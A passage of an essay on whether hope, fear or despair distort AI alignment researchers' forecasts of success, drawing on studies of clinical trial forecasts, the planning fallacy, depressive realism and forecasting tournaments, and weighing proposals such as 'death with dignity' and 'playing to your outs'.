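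Under the threshold penalty, once the evidence supports a probability of success above about 71%, the person gives failure no chance at all. Burgh and Melo call this censoring. That person would be counting on success rather than hoping for it.

In the relative-entropy model, a stronger desire always produces a larger shift. If the hopeful researcher, whose log odds have moved by 0.65, cared twice as much about success, her estimate would rise from 45% to 61%. But the model gives absurd results when the stakes are high. In the card experiment that asked for probabilities, the payoff moved students' answers by about 0.1 in log odds per dollar. At that rate, a $20 prize would raise a 30% estimate to 76%, and a $100 prize would raise it above 99.9%, yet people with raffle tickets for a car don't feel certain that they will win.

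Either the value people place on a prize grows much more slowly than its size, or the drawbacks of distorting a belief grow with the stakes. The second is plausible because, as Burgh and Melo note, those drawbacks may include the losses people suffer from acting on false beliefs. We therefore can't conclude that researchers' estimates are enormously biased just because the stakes of alignment are enormous.

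The model also predicts what wishful thinkers choose. Suppose a funder values a safe option at 50, and a gamble at 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with an even chance of each. Based on the evidence, the two options are equally good. If desire multiplies the odds of success by 7/3, the funder gives the gamble a 70% chance of succeeding, and it seems worth about 60 even after subtracting the relative-entropy penalty. The safe option still seems worth 50, because desire can't change the probability of a certain result. If continued AI development were the gamble and a slowdown the safe option, the funder would choose continued development.

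## Do people overestimate the success of projects they work on?

Alignment researchers work toward the outcome they want, whereas card players and sports fans can't influence the draw or the score. Researchers' forecasts may therefore also depend on how capable and committed they feel, a complication that Krizan and Windschitl set aside. Studies of clinical investigators and students suggest that people often overestimate how well their own projects will go, and especially how soon they will finish.

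Wanting a project to succeed is only one possible cause of high estimates. People may focus on their plans and neglect the base rate, which is how often similar projects succeed. Those who start a project may be the ones who already thought it was promising. They may also overstate their confidence to win over funders. And some high estimates are correct, because people working on a project know things that outsiders don't.

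### Investigators' forecasts for their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the scientists in charge of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each gave separate probabilities that their trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish by the date first registered. The researchers then waited for the results.

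| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | Happened | Usual rate | Overestimate in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 48.3% | 0.66 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 54.0% | 1.61 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 27.3% | 2.82 |

The usual rates are the researchers' own estimates from records of other trials. The last column compares the average forecast with what happened. For forecasts of a significant benefit, the overestimate is almost the same as the hopeful alignment researcher's 0.65.

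Desire alone does not explain this pattern well. Investigators presumably want their treatment to work at least as much as they want to finish on time, yet they overestimated the chance of finishing on time about four times as much, measured in log odds. The three rows cover different sets of trials, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Neglect of base rates fits the results better. Benjamin and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.52 on finishing dates. Someone who knew nothing about the individual trials and gave the usual rate of 27.3% for each would have scored 0.14.

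The investigators did have some inside knowledge about their treatments. When a trial that found a benefit was compared with one that did not, the investigator on the successful trial had given the higher probability about 76% of the time. For finishing dates, the figure was 55%, barely better than chance. But, as with the cancer patients, inside knowledge can't justify an average forecast above the actual success rate. Investigators gave their trials a 60% chance of success on average, and 43% succeeded.

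Some of the highest forecasts were hard to justify even before the results were known. Scientists often make a trial large enough to have an 80% chance of a significant result if the treatment works as well as they assume. Even an investigator who was certain of that assumption should therefore have forecast only 80%, but 22% of the investigators forecast 90% or more.

Selection could make people overestimate their projects' chances without any wishful thinking. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of success, and scientists' estimates of that chance are normally distributed around 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If only those who put the chance at 40% or more work on the treatment, their average estimate will be about 45%. That 15-point overestimate is as large as the gap between the two alignment researchers.

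Comparing insiders with outsiders would help to test whether people overestimate the success of projects they work on. Benjamin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurologists working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts were. That result is evidence against the idea that optimists are more likely to join a project, and against the idea that working on a project makes people overrate it. Hope could still have biased both groups, since the independent experts presumably wanted the treatment to work too.

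The investigators were answering a survey rather than applying for a grant, but Benjamin and colleagues accept that some may have expressed confidence despite private doubts. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, and only 17% of those invited replied. But the results may understate the optimism about treatments, because investigators may report successful trials sooner.

Pressure to impress may have been stronger in a trial of radiotherapy for melanoma that had spread to the brain. *Accrual to a randomised trial of adjuvant whole brain radiotherapy* reports that only 4 of 17 hospital forecasts of patient recruitment came within 50% of the actual number. Hospitals generally promised fewer patients when they signed contracts, and those numbers were more accurate. They may have exaggerated at first to join the trial, or learned in the meantime how hard recruitment would be. Hospitals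 that checked their records forecast better than those that relied on memory, which again suggests that forecasters neglect base rates.

### The planning fallacy

The investigators' forecasts of finishing dates are an example of the planning fallacy. *Backward planning* describes this as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer. Professionals do this too. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) recounts a study in which technicians and engineers gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the time a planned overhaul took. Even the longest times in these ranges were too short.

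*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. When people made predictions, they pictured the steps of their plan and paid little attention to past tasks. If they thought of past delays, they blamed causes that seemed unlikely to recur. The bias shrank when the researchers had people explain how their past experience applied to the task at hand.

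These findings support the explanation that people neglect base rates, but they do not rule out desire as a cause. Someone predicting another person's finishing date lacks that person's detailed plan and also cares less about the date. To separate the two explanations, researchers had to vary how much people wanted to finish early.

In 1997, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald reported that people who expected a tax refund or another reward for finishing quickly made more optimistic predictions about when they would finish than people who did not. The refund comparison is the weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign refunds at random.

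MacDonald's thesis shows why even the reward experiments are hard to interpret. She had people solve two timed sets of anagrams and predict how long a third would take. Some could win a prize for finishing quickly, some for an accurate prediction, some for both and some for neither. In her second experiment, the prize for speed led people to predict shorter times, but it also made them finish sooner.

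Some of the added optimism was therefore justified. For example, people might predict 10 minutes and take 12 without a prize, but predict 7 and take 10 with one. Their predictions would then fall by three minutes, but their error would grow by only one because they also finished two minutes sooner. If hope makes an alignment researcher work harder, some of her added optimism is justified too.

The reasons people gave were more suggestive of motivated reasoning. Those who could win a prize for speed were more likely to dismiss their earlier times and expect to improve, while those who could win one for accuracy were more likely to average their earlier times. Desire may therefore work partly by making people neglect base rates, in which case the two explanations are compatible. MacDonald's results were mixed, however. The accuracy prize increased the optimistic bias in her first experiment,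 mainly because people took longer to solve the anagrams, but not in her second.

MacDonald also describes an experiment in which people first estimated how long a task would take without knowing whether they would have to do it. Those who were then required to come in gave a shorter second estimate. Selection can't explain the change, because the same people made both estimates, and they had no funder to impress. They may have given a shorter estimate because they wanted a tedious job to be short.

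*Motivated Procrastination* gives clearer evidence of wishful thinking, because it concerns how much work a task requires and not only how fast someone will do it. Workers had four weeks to complete a tedious task of unknown length, and the experiment varied how much room they had for motivated reasoning. Those with more room became more optimistic about the task and therefore put off more of the work. Similarly, an alignment researcher who wrongly believes that little work remains might start on the hard part too late.

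Working with others may increase this optimism. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reported three studies in which people made less realistic time predictions after discussing a task as a group. They tended to focus on encouraging facts, such as their team-mates' ability. They may also have wanted to seem positive to one another, which would be a milder form of the pressure from funders.

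Part of the planning fallacy may involve no wish at all. People often remember past tasks as shorter than they were, so even somebody who consults her memory honestly may predict too little time. Nor does every kind of project run far over its forecast. In one of two sets of projects that PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* examined, costs and durations showed little or no planning fallacy, and the small delays were about the same for large projects as for small ones. (PMI is a professional association for project managers.)

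### Deciding whether, and planning how

Starting to plan may itself make a person more optimistic. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) proposed in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* that people are fairly realistic while they decide whether to pursue a goal and less realistic once they start planning how to reach it.

In one experiment, students were randomly assigned to one of two exercises. Some listed the good and bad consequences of each choice in an unresolved personal decision, such as whether to go to graduate school. Others listed the five most important steps of a project they had already decided on, and wrote when, where and how they would take each one. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they and the average student were to suffer various misfortunes.

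In the second of the paper's three studies, students rated their risk of four misfortunes that people can partly control, such as divorce, and four that they can hardly control, such as diabetes. For the partly controllable misfortunes, planners rated their own risk a total of 8.3 points below the average student's, compared with 3.4 points for those who had been deciding. For the other four, the gaps were 5.0 and 2.4 points. Students who did neither exercise gave answers much like the deciders', which suggests that planning raised optimism and not that deciding lowered it. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers tested those students separately, in a classroom.

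Random assignment rules out selection here, and the students had no funder to persuade. Planning a project also gave them no information about diabetes. Harris and colleagues' statistical objection to surveys of this kind does not easily explain a difference between randomly assigned groups. But both groups presumably wanted to avoid diabetes equally, so the experiment did not vary desire. Planning could make people more optimistic without making them want the outcome more.

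The students did not estimate whether their projects would succeed. The third study came closer to measuring this. In it, 80 men at the University of Munich reported what they thought about while considering a decision or a chosen project. On average, those who had yet to decide listed 1.65 good consequences and 1.85 bad ones, while those who had chosen a project but not started it listed 1.20 good ones and 0.24 bad ones. These consequences concerned whether the project was worth doing. Thoughts about whether it would work were rare in every group, and the groups did not differ reliably in how many they reported.

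Other experiments concern outcomes that people are trying to bring about. In one described by Taylor and Gollwitzer, people tried to turn on a light by pressing or not pressing a button, but their choice had no effect. When the light came on often, people who had been planning thought they controlled it, while those who had been deciding did not. In *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, 151 people predicted when they would complete personal goals, and planners expected to finish sooner than deciders. A second study of 78 people found the same difference among those with little motivation to complete the task.

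According to Keller and Gollwitzer (2017), these states of mind carry over to later, unrelated tasks. An alignment researcher who has spent the morning planning experiments might therefore give a higher probability of success that afternoon than she would have given while deciding whether to enter the field. But Taylor and Gollwitzer measured these effects straight after the exercise, so their results can't show whether years of planning have a lasting effect.

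### What a correlation of 0.43 leaves open

Surveys often find that people expect the futures they want. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* (Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues, 2022) used the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion over several rounds. In a later round, 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated how desirable each of 35 scenarios was, how common it was in 2021, and how common it would be in 2030. Desirability and the 2030 estimates had a correlation of 0.43.

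Wishful thinking would produce a correlation between how desirable people find an outcome and how likely they think it is, but so would accurate forecasting. People thought it highly desirable that colleagues could always join a meeting remotely, and expected this to be 85% likely by 2030. They strongly disliked the idea of webcams photographing staff every ten minutes, and gave it a 27% chance. Employers have good reasons to offer what staff like and avoid what staff hate, so a forecaster with no preference might have given similar answers.

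Desirability also correlated at 0.33 with how common people thought the scenarios already were in 2021. Some of its 0.43 correlation with the 2030 estimates may therefore come from people expecting present conditions to continue. If the 2021 and 2030 estimates correlated at 0.6, for example, controlling for the 2021 estimates would reduce 0.43 to about 0.31.

A single correlation also mixes differences between scenarios with differences between people. If everyone likes and expects remote meetings, the correlation rises even though people don't differ in what they want. Wishful thinking would be more plausible if, for a given scenario, the people who liked it more also thought it more likely. Even then, someone whose employer had successfully introduced flexible hours might both like them and have good evidence that they will spread. Selection might matter too, because the survey left out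 people who never worked from home. Pressure from funders is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were not seeking money for any of the scenarios.

### Which explanations apply to alignment research

The studies of trials and tasks apply most directly to an alignment researcher's forecasts for her own project, such as whether a method for detecting deception will work by the spring. Errors in such forecasts can compound. Suppose alignment succeeds only if five projects all work, and each has a 79% chance once the earlier ones have worked. The chance that all five work is about 31%. If each team estimates 85% instead, the combined estimate is 44%. An error of six points per project therefore produces nearly the whole gap between the two researchers in the running example.

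Researchers very probably neglect base rates when they make these project forecasts, because experienced scientists do so as well as students, and it does not require a strong wish for success. This neglect matters even more if alignment methods must be ready before AI systems become much more powerful, because a researcher who underestimates how long the work will take will then overestimate its chance of success. For a single project, she could look up how comparable ones turned out, but alignment as a whole has no such record.

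People tend to work on what they think will succeed, so researchers are probably too optimistic about the methods they have chosen. The effect of this selection on their estimates for alignment as a whole is less clear. Some people join the field because they think disaster is likely, and others may stay in it because they are naturally optimistic.

Pressure from funders could also push stated estimates up or down. Someone seeking money for a particular method has a reason to sound confident in it, while someone seeking money for the whole field has a reason to stress that the problem is unsolved. A researcher might overstate the chances of her own project and understate those of alignment in general in the same grant application.

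Researchers also have inside knowledge, because they see unpublished results and know which experiments failed. That knowledge can justify one team's high estimate, but not a set of forecasts that together predict more successes than the field will have. The experiments with rewards and the tedious task make it plausible that wanting success adds to researchers' optimism about their own work. None of these studies shows how much it raises their estimates for alignment as a whole.

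## Can fear or despair distort estimates in the other direction?

A researcher who has given up hope may no longer overestimate the chance of success because she wants it, but she could still be biased in the other direction. Fear of catastrophe, preparing for disappointment and low mood could all lower her estimate, and if she has warned about AI in public, she may have reasons to go on believing her own warnings.

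### Poisonous apples

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, tested whether people think an outcome more likely when it is worse. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), describes the experiments in detail. Participants saw an orchard drawn as 2,236 coloured cells, each standing for an apple tree. Grey trees had good apples and yellow trees had bad ones. Some participants read that the yellow trees' apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Others read that these apples were sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the girl would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

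Both groups saw the same three pictures, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard. Estimates were higher when the apples were poisonous. The reported statistics imply an average difference of about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each of two repeats, with roughly 400 people in all. These differences are much smaller than the hopeful researcher's 15 points, but they came from a made-up story about a stranger's child.

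The effect disappeared when Harris changed the story. In the new version, a pilot short of fuel had to drop a bomb, which would fall either in a river or on land. People gave about the same chance of its hitting land whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris attributes this to the pilot having no choices left, while the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard. Underestimating the danger could lead to the daughter's death, while overestimating it would only waste some effort, so people may lean towards overestimating it.

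To test this, the researchers told some participants that the farmer had run out of ways to protect his daughter. They told others that he was considering an electric fence and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average. Another experiment, about debris falling from training aircraft, showed a similar pattern, but the effect of severity did not differ significantly between the versions with and without a decision.

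If Harris is right, these people were cautious rather than fearful, since a danger nobody can prevent should be at least as frightening as a preventable one. Fear may have its own effect. Harris cites an experiment by Lerner and Keltner in which people made to feel afraid were more pessimistic about the future than people made to feel happy or angry.

An AI catastrophe would be severe, and people ask for estimates of it partly to decide what to do, so the conditions for excessive caution are present. Suppose a researcher thinks the evidence supports a probability of catastrophe between 10% and 50%, and finds every figure in that range equally plausible, so that her middle figure is 30%. If underestimating by a point is three times as bad as overestimating by a point, she minimises the expected harm from error by saying 40%, which leaves only a one-in-four chance that the right figure is higher.

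That may be a reasonable way to choose a warning, but a funder who takes the 40% as a forecast and then adds his own margin of safety will count the same danger twice. It is unclear whether the orchard participants changed their credences or only their answers. Harris thinks their credences changed, but his evidence is indirect, such as the fact that the participants who contacted the researchers afterwards wanted to know only how accurate they had been.

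### Arousal and bracing

Strong feelings may also raise estimates of whichever outcome a person is thinking about. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, proposes that having a stake in an outcome arouses people, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. In his experiments, arousal raised likelihood judgments, and people judged both desirable and undesirable events more likely than similar neutral ones. He also found both optimism and pessimism among soccer fans, and argues that people are optimistic when they focus on success and pessimistic when they focus on failure.

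On this account, an alignment researcher could overestimate both success and failure. She might say 45% when a colleague asks about the chance of success, and 70% a week later when a journalist asks about the chance of failure. These add up to 115%, so asking her both questions together would expose the inconsistency. The bomb experiments don't fit this account easily, because the destruction of a city should provoke stronger emotions than a crater in a field. But people reading a short story online may not have felt much about either.

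A different kind of pessimism is what psychologists call bracing, in which people may become less optimistic as they get closer to learning an outcome. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* reports a study of 625 university students who predicted their chemistry grades just after each exam, and again a few days later, just before seeing the result. Their second predictions tended to be lower.

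Bracing briefly reduced the distress of a bad grade, but it also made students learn less from their errors. For example, a student might first expect 85, lower her estimate to 78 while waiting, and get 75. She would feel she was wrong by 3 points rather than 10, so she would have less reason to correct her first impression after the next exam.

As a California vote on legalising cannabis approached, well-informed voters similarly tended to lower their expectations that the measure would pass (Krizan and Sweeny, 2013, *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*). They may have been bracing for disappointment or following the polls. Similarly, an alignment researcher who thinks the decisive systems are only a year or two away might already be bracing. If her estimate of success fell as AI improved, she could easily mistake the effect of bracing for a response to the evidence.

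### Are depressed people more realistic?

Someone who despairs of alignment may feel that she has stopped fooling herself. Depressive realism, a popular theory in psychology, seems to support her. According to this theory, mildly depressed people judge more accurately than others because they lack the usual comforting illusions.

The claim comes from an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students did several rounds of a button-and-light task like the one in the planning experiment, then judged how much control they had over the light. The correct answer is the share of presses followed by light, minus the share of non-presses followed by light (Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell, 2018, *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*). In the crucial version, the two shares were equal, so the students had no control. Students who were not depressed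 thought they had some. The depressed students' answers were closer to zero, but not exactly zero.

Even if this result is sound, the depressed students may not have been more realistic in general. One theory is that people differ in how they treat the pauses between rounds. Suppose the light comes on after 15 of 20 presses and after 15 of 20 non-presses, so control is 75% − 75% = 0. Someone who also counts 20 pauses as rounds in which she didn't press and the light stayed off will think it came on after 15 of 40 non-presses, and will estimate her control as 75% − 37.5% = 37.5%. Depressed people might ignore the pauses because they are preoccupied with their own thoughts. That would make them accurate about the light without making them good forecasters.

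Venkatesh and colleagues randomly assigned 28 clinically depressed people and 39 others either to dwell on their feelings or to picture neutral scenes, then tested them. All the groups overestimated their control to a similar degree. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022) ran a larger version with about 250 people recruited online and 134 students, and also failed to reproduce the original result. Depression made little difference among the students, but in the online group, more depressed people overestimated their control more. Depression also did not make people less overconfident about their scores on an intelligence test.

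The theory may still hold for some tasks. Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026), in *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 participants and found that depressed people were slightly less accurate overall, by 0.09 standard deviations. Depressed people were more likely to have an advantage when they judged control over outcomes, worked on complex problems or made judgments about themselves. Forecasting alignment is complex, but it is not mainly a judgment about oneself.

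Studies of forecasting give mixed results:

- Jain, Bearden and Filipowicz (2013), in *Depression and forecast accuracy*, collected probabilities for the 2010 football World Cup. The more depressed forecasters were less accurate, mainly because they neglected base rates.
- Jannati, Khalaf and Nguyen, in *The Up Side of Being Down*, found that amateur and professional forecasts of company earnings on a public website became more accurate when more of the US population had mild depression. But they compared population rates with forecasts, so the result does not show that the depressed forecasters were the accurate ones.
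- Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, describes a study in which 372 adults estimated the chances of everyday events over the next month and later reported which had happened. Highly depressed people underestimated how often good things would happen to them, and the least depressed people overestimated it.

The last result is the most useful here because it compares both groups' expectations with what they later reported, and neither group was realistic. However, all these studies concern depression, which affects much of a person's life, while a researcher can despair about alignment and be otherwise cheerful. The studies undermine the idea that gloom makes people more accurate, but they do not measure how losing one particular hope affects an estimate.

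### Motives for believing in doom

Pessimism about AI might also have social causes. A researcher who has warned of catastrophe for ten years may have friends who agree with her, a reputation that depends on the warnings, and work that seems important because the danger seems great. If she lowered her p(doom) from 60% to 10%, she might lose some of her standing and sense of purpose. Wanting to have been right so far is enough to bias her, even if she doesn't want a catastrophe. When a safety method fails in a laboratory test, part of her may welcome the result because it supports her warnings without hurting anybody.

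Many people who fear AI would reply that they would much prefer to be wrong. They often like technology and expect well-aligned AI to cure diseases that could kill them or their families. A convincing argument that AI is safe would let them support building it, so they may be tempted to overrate such arguments. The same researcher could want alignment to succeed and also want her warnings to prove justified. Which desire affects her estimate more is an empirical question, and showing that she has one of them does not answer it.

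It is also too easy to find a motive for any view. AI developers can gain money and status by playing down the risks, and critics could accuse people who warn about nuclear war or climate change of needing the disasters they predict. A better test would compare researchers who have published their estimates with researchers who hold the same estimates but haven't published them. If reputation affects estimates, those who have published a high p(doom) should lower it less after reading the same encouraging result. Even then, the people who publish may already have been more certain.

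### People who expect several disasters

If somebody worries about AI because of specific evidence about AI, that evidence should not make them expect unrelated disasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), allows a rough check. It brought together 170 people to forecast threats to humanity. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, and half were experts on the risks. The experts worried more about AI than the superforecasters did. They also gave higher probabilities that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, including a natural pathogen, which would not depend on AI. The table gives the median forecasts after the two groups debated the questions together.

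| Type of pathogen and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% | 1.6 |
| Natural, by 2030 | 0.5% | 1% | 0.7 |
| Engineered, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Natural, by 2050 | 1.69% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Engineered, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% | 1.0 |
| Natural, by 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% | 0.9 |

For 2100, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters is almost as large for natural pathogens as for engineered ones, which is what we would expect if the experts were more pessimistic about everything. A general shift of 0.9 in log odds would also raise a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe to about 11%. But for the two earlier dates, the groups differed much more about engineered pathogens than natural ones, so a constant shift cannot fully explain the gap.

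The pattern could have several causes besides a gloomy temperament. People who expect disasters may choose to study them. The experts may share a belief that governments respond badly to emergencies, which might be true and would reasonably raise their estimates for many risks at once. Some of them study pandemics and may know more about natural ones than the superforecasters do. The experts may also be less used to very small probabilities and write 1% when they mean "very unlikely".

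The superforecasters could equally be too optimistic about everything. Clancy leans towards their estimates, but superforecasters earned their reputation on short-run questions, and nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100. The medians describe groups, so they don't show whether the individuals most worried about AI were also the most worried about natural pandemics. It would help to ask each person about disasters with long records, such as large volcanic eruptions. If the people who gave the highest estimates of AI risk also overestimated the risk of eruptions, general pessimism would be a more likely explanation of their views on AI.

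### When two biases meet

A low estimate of alignment success is no better evidence of clear judgment than a high one. Suppose the hopeful researcher gives up after a bad year and lowers her estimate from 45% to 18%, although the evidence still supports 30%. Her log odds were about 0.65 too high and are now about 0.67 too low, so her error is about as large as before, even though she may feel that she has become realistic.

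Opposite biases can also cancel. If the correct estimate is 30%, and hope adds 0.65 to a researcher's log odds of success while caution subtracts 0.65, she will still say 30%. If she then stopped hoping but stayed just as cautious, her forecast would get worse.

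## How do AI safety writers propose to hope without changing their forecasts?

Several AI safety writers think that humanity will probably fail to align advanced AI, and they have proposed ways to keep working without pretending otherwise. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some action would help slightly. To avoid this, they could change their psychology so that bad odds no longer discourage them, change their beliefs about the odds, or change their goals. Changing beliefs is risky because one false belief leads to others. A researcher who convinces herself that her method will work may then misjudge how dangerous new AI systems are and what other people should do about them.

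Most of the proposals try to change goals or feelings without changing the forecast. None of the writers reports a controlled test, so the evidence that these methods work comes mainly from self-reports.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, proposed a goal he called "death with dignity". He thought nobody had a plan likely to work, and suggested that people stop setting their hearts on survival and instead try to raise humanity's log odds of surviving. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, points out that Yudkowsky had said much the same on other days, so the proposal was not an April Fools' joke.

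A researcher who follows this advice estimates how much each possible project would multiply the odds of survival, chooses the one that would multiply them most, and takes satisfaction in that contribution whatever the outcome. The table shows the effect of a project that doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
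| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 | 0.69 |

Thirteen projects that each doubled the odds would together raise a 0.01% chance to about 45%. The first, like the project in the first row, would look worthless in percentage points because it would add only 0.01, while the last would add 16. But leaving out either one would reduce the final chance to about 29%.

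The new goal might also protect the forecast. Someone who wants to double the odds of survival can succeed while believing that the chance is 0.01%, so she has less motive to think survival likely than someone who cares only about surviving. However, she may instead become overconfident about the new goal. Nobody can observe whether a project raised the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02%, so a researcher who badly wants to have helped could easily believe that hers did. Even clinical investigators, who knew they would see the results, were too optimistic about their own trials.

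Log odds are also a strange thing to maximise when the effect of an action is uncertain. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival, and another gives either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The second is better for survival because its average chance is 0.55%. But its average log odds are −5.75, compared with −5.29 for the first, so someone who took the goal literally would choose the first.

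She would also have a reason to avoid information, even though the goal is meant to help people face the facts. If she now puts the chance at 0.55%, her log odds are −5.20, and she should expect them to fall to −5.75 on average once she learns whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. She can avoid this problem by counting only how much her actions add to the odds, not how her estimate changes as she learns more. She can also use log odds as a short-term score, much as a gambler stakes only part of her money on each bet so that she can keep playing, and return to plain probabilities for the most important decisions.

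### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's goal but finds the name depressing, because it reminds him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. The player admits she will probably lose, works out which cards could save her, and plays so that she wins if she draws one.

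Suppose a card player has one draw left, and two of her 40 remaining cards would save her. Her chance is 5%. She gains nothing by losing by a smaller margin, so she plays as if she will draw one of those two cards. If a spectator offered her a bet, she would still put the chance at 5%. This is close to Pettit's idea that hopeful people act as if they will succeed without believing it.

Alignment researchers don't know what could save them, unlike a *Magic* player, who knows what is in her deck. Ladish therefore expects them to spend much of their time looking for outs. They might search for better alignment methods, recruit talented people, or find policies that slow the race between AI developers.

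Ladish also wants to keep hope, and thinks he can do so while believing the odds are grim. Imagining a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning. Bovens worried about this kind of vivid picturing. Ladish is confident that he still sees the odds clearly, but he could feel that way even if the picturing had affected him.

The main objection is that playing to your outs invites people to plan around convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky had already warned against this in 2022. Someone learns a discouraging fact, reasons that everybody is doomed if it is true, and decides that she may as well plan as if it were false. She then does the same with the next discouraging fact. People who reason like this rarely count their assumptions, but if she makes three, each with a 30% chance of being right, there is less than a 3% chance that the world is the one she planned for.

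Ladish agrees that his framing carries this risk and tells people to resist it. He distinguishes comfortable assumptions from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires four things, each with a 30% chance once the others are in place. The chance of getting all four is 0.8%. A researcher who raises one of them to 60% doubles the total to 1.6%. That is worth doing even though the other three probably won't all happen, and she can do it without believing that they will.

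This is a good reason to work on one part of an unlikely plan. But it helps a researcher only if she can distinguish what every successful plan requires from what her favourite plan requires, and a hopeful person is likely to confuse the two.

She may also harm outs that she hasn't noticed. Say she knows of one route to survival, which has a 1% chance if she is careful and a 2% chance if she gambles everything on it. Routes that nobody has thought of yet offer another 4%, but her gamble would halve that, perhaps by making an enemy of a company whose help turns out to be essential. The gamble would then cut the total chance of survival from 5% to 4%, although she thinks it doubles the chance from 1% to 2%.

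### Nine failed predictions

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, saw people adopt convenient assumptions in a planning exercise. He asked volunteers to write a complete plan for a level of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players normally learn by trying things out. They had to give each step a probability and aim to solve the level on the first attempt.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each decided the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. All three were wrong. Each then did the same with a second and a third assumption, and only one researcher lowered the probability, to 60%. All nine assumptions were false. If the probabilities had been well calibrated, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 40,000.

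A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, gave each about a 50% chance, and was surprised every time by what went wrong.

The exercise involved only a few volunteers, and Arnold didn't vary how much they wanted to solve the puzzle. They may have been overconfident for reasons unrelated to hope, such as inexperience with the game. But their explanation suggests that hope played a part. They said they would not normally have believed the assumption, and then gave it 70% because the level would otherwise be unsolvable.

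That reasoning is more defensible in a puzzle than it sounds, because the designers made sure every level has a solution. Suppose an assumption starts with a 10% chance of being true, and a player can find no solution that works without it. If she would overlook such a solution only 5% of the time, her estimate should rise to about 69%. If she would overlook it half the time, her estimate should rise to only about 18%. The players' mistake was overestimating how thoroughly they had searched.

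Unlike the puzzle, alignment is not guaranteed to have a solution. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment has no workable solution if the assumption is false. Then even a researcher who overlooks only 5% of solutions should raise the assumption's probability only from 10% to about 15%. The objection therefore makes the puzzle players' reasoning somewhat more excusable, but it makes the same reasoning look worse in alignment research.

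### Taking long-odds bets

Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, argues in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) that people can motivate themselves without self-deception. She contrasts a scout, who wants an accurate map, with a soldier, who defends what she already believes or wants to be true. In an interview about the book, Noahpinion's *Julia Galef*, she cites Jeff Bezos, who thought Amazon had about a 30% chance of success, and Elon Musk, who gave Tesla and SpaceX 10% each. Both men went ahead because success would be worth so much and they could tolerate failure.

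Her method is to estimate the odds honestly, multiply them by what success is worth, and check whether you could bear the loss. A founder who stakes $1 million on a 10% chance of $30 million would get back $3 million on average. The founder can start the company even though she expects it to fail.

The method suits alignment because a researcher's work can be worth doing whether the chance of success is 30% or 45%. The possible outcome is harder to accept, since nobody would call human extinction a tolerable loss. But if alignment fails, it would probably have failed without her too, so she is risking her career by working on it, rather than humanity's survival.

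Bezos and Musk show that some people can work hard without expecting to succeed, but not that most people can. We hear about these two only because their companies survived, and other founders may have made equally honest estimates and given up. One reader of the interview objected that most people find it much harder to get excited about a long shot than to fool themselves about the odds. As a graduate student in mathematics, the reader had tried one proof strategy after another, knowing that most would fail, and found it dispiriting despite loving the subject. Bury's finding that hope and persistence tend to go together is only weak evidence against this objection.

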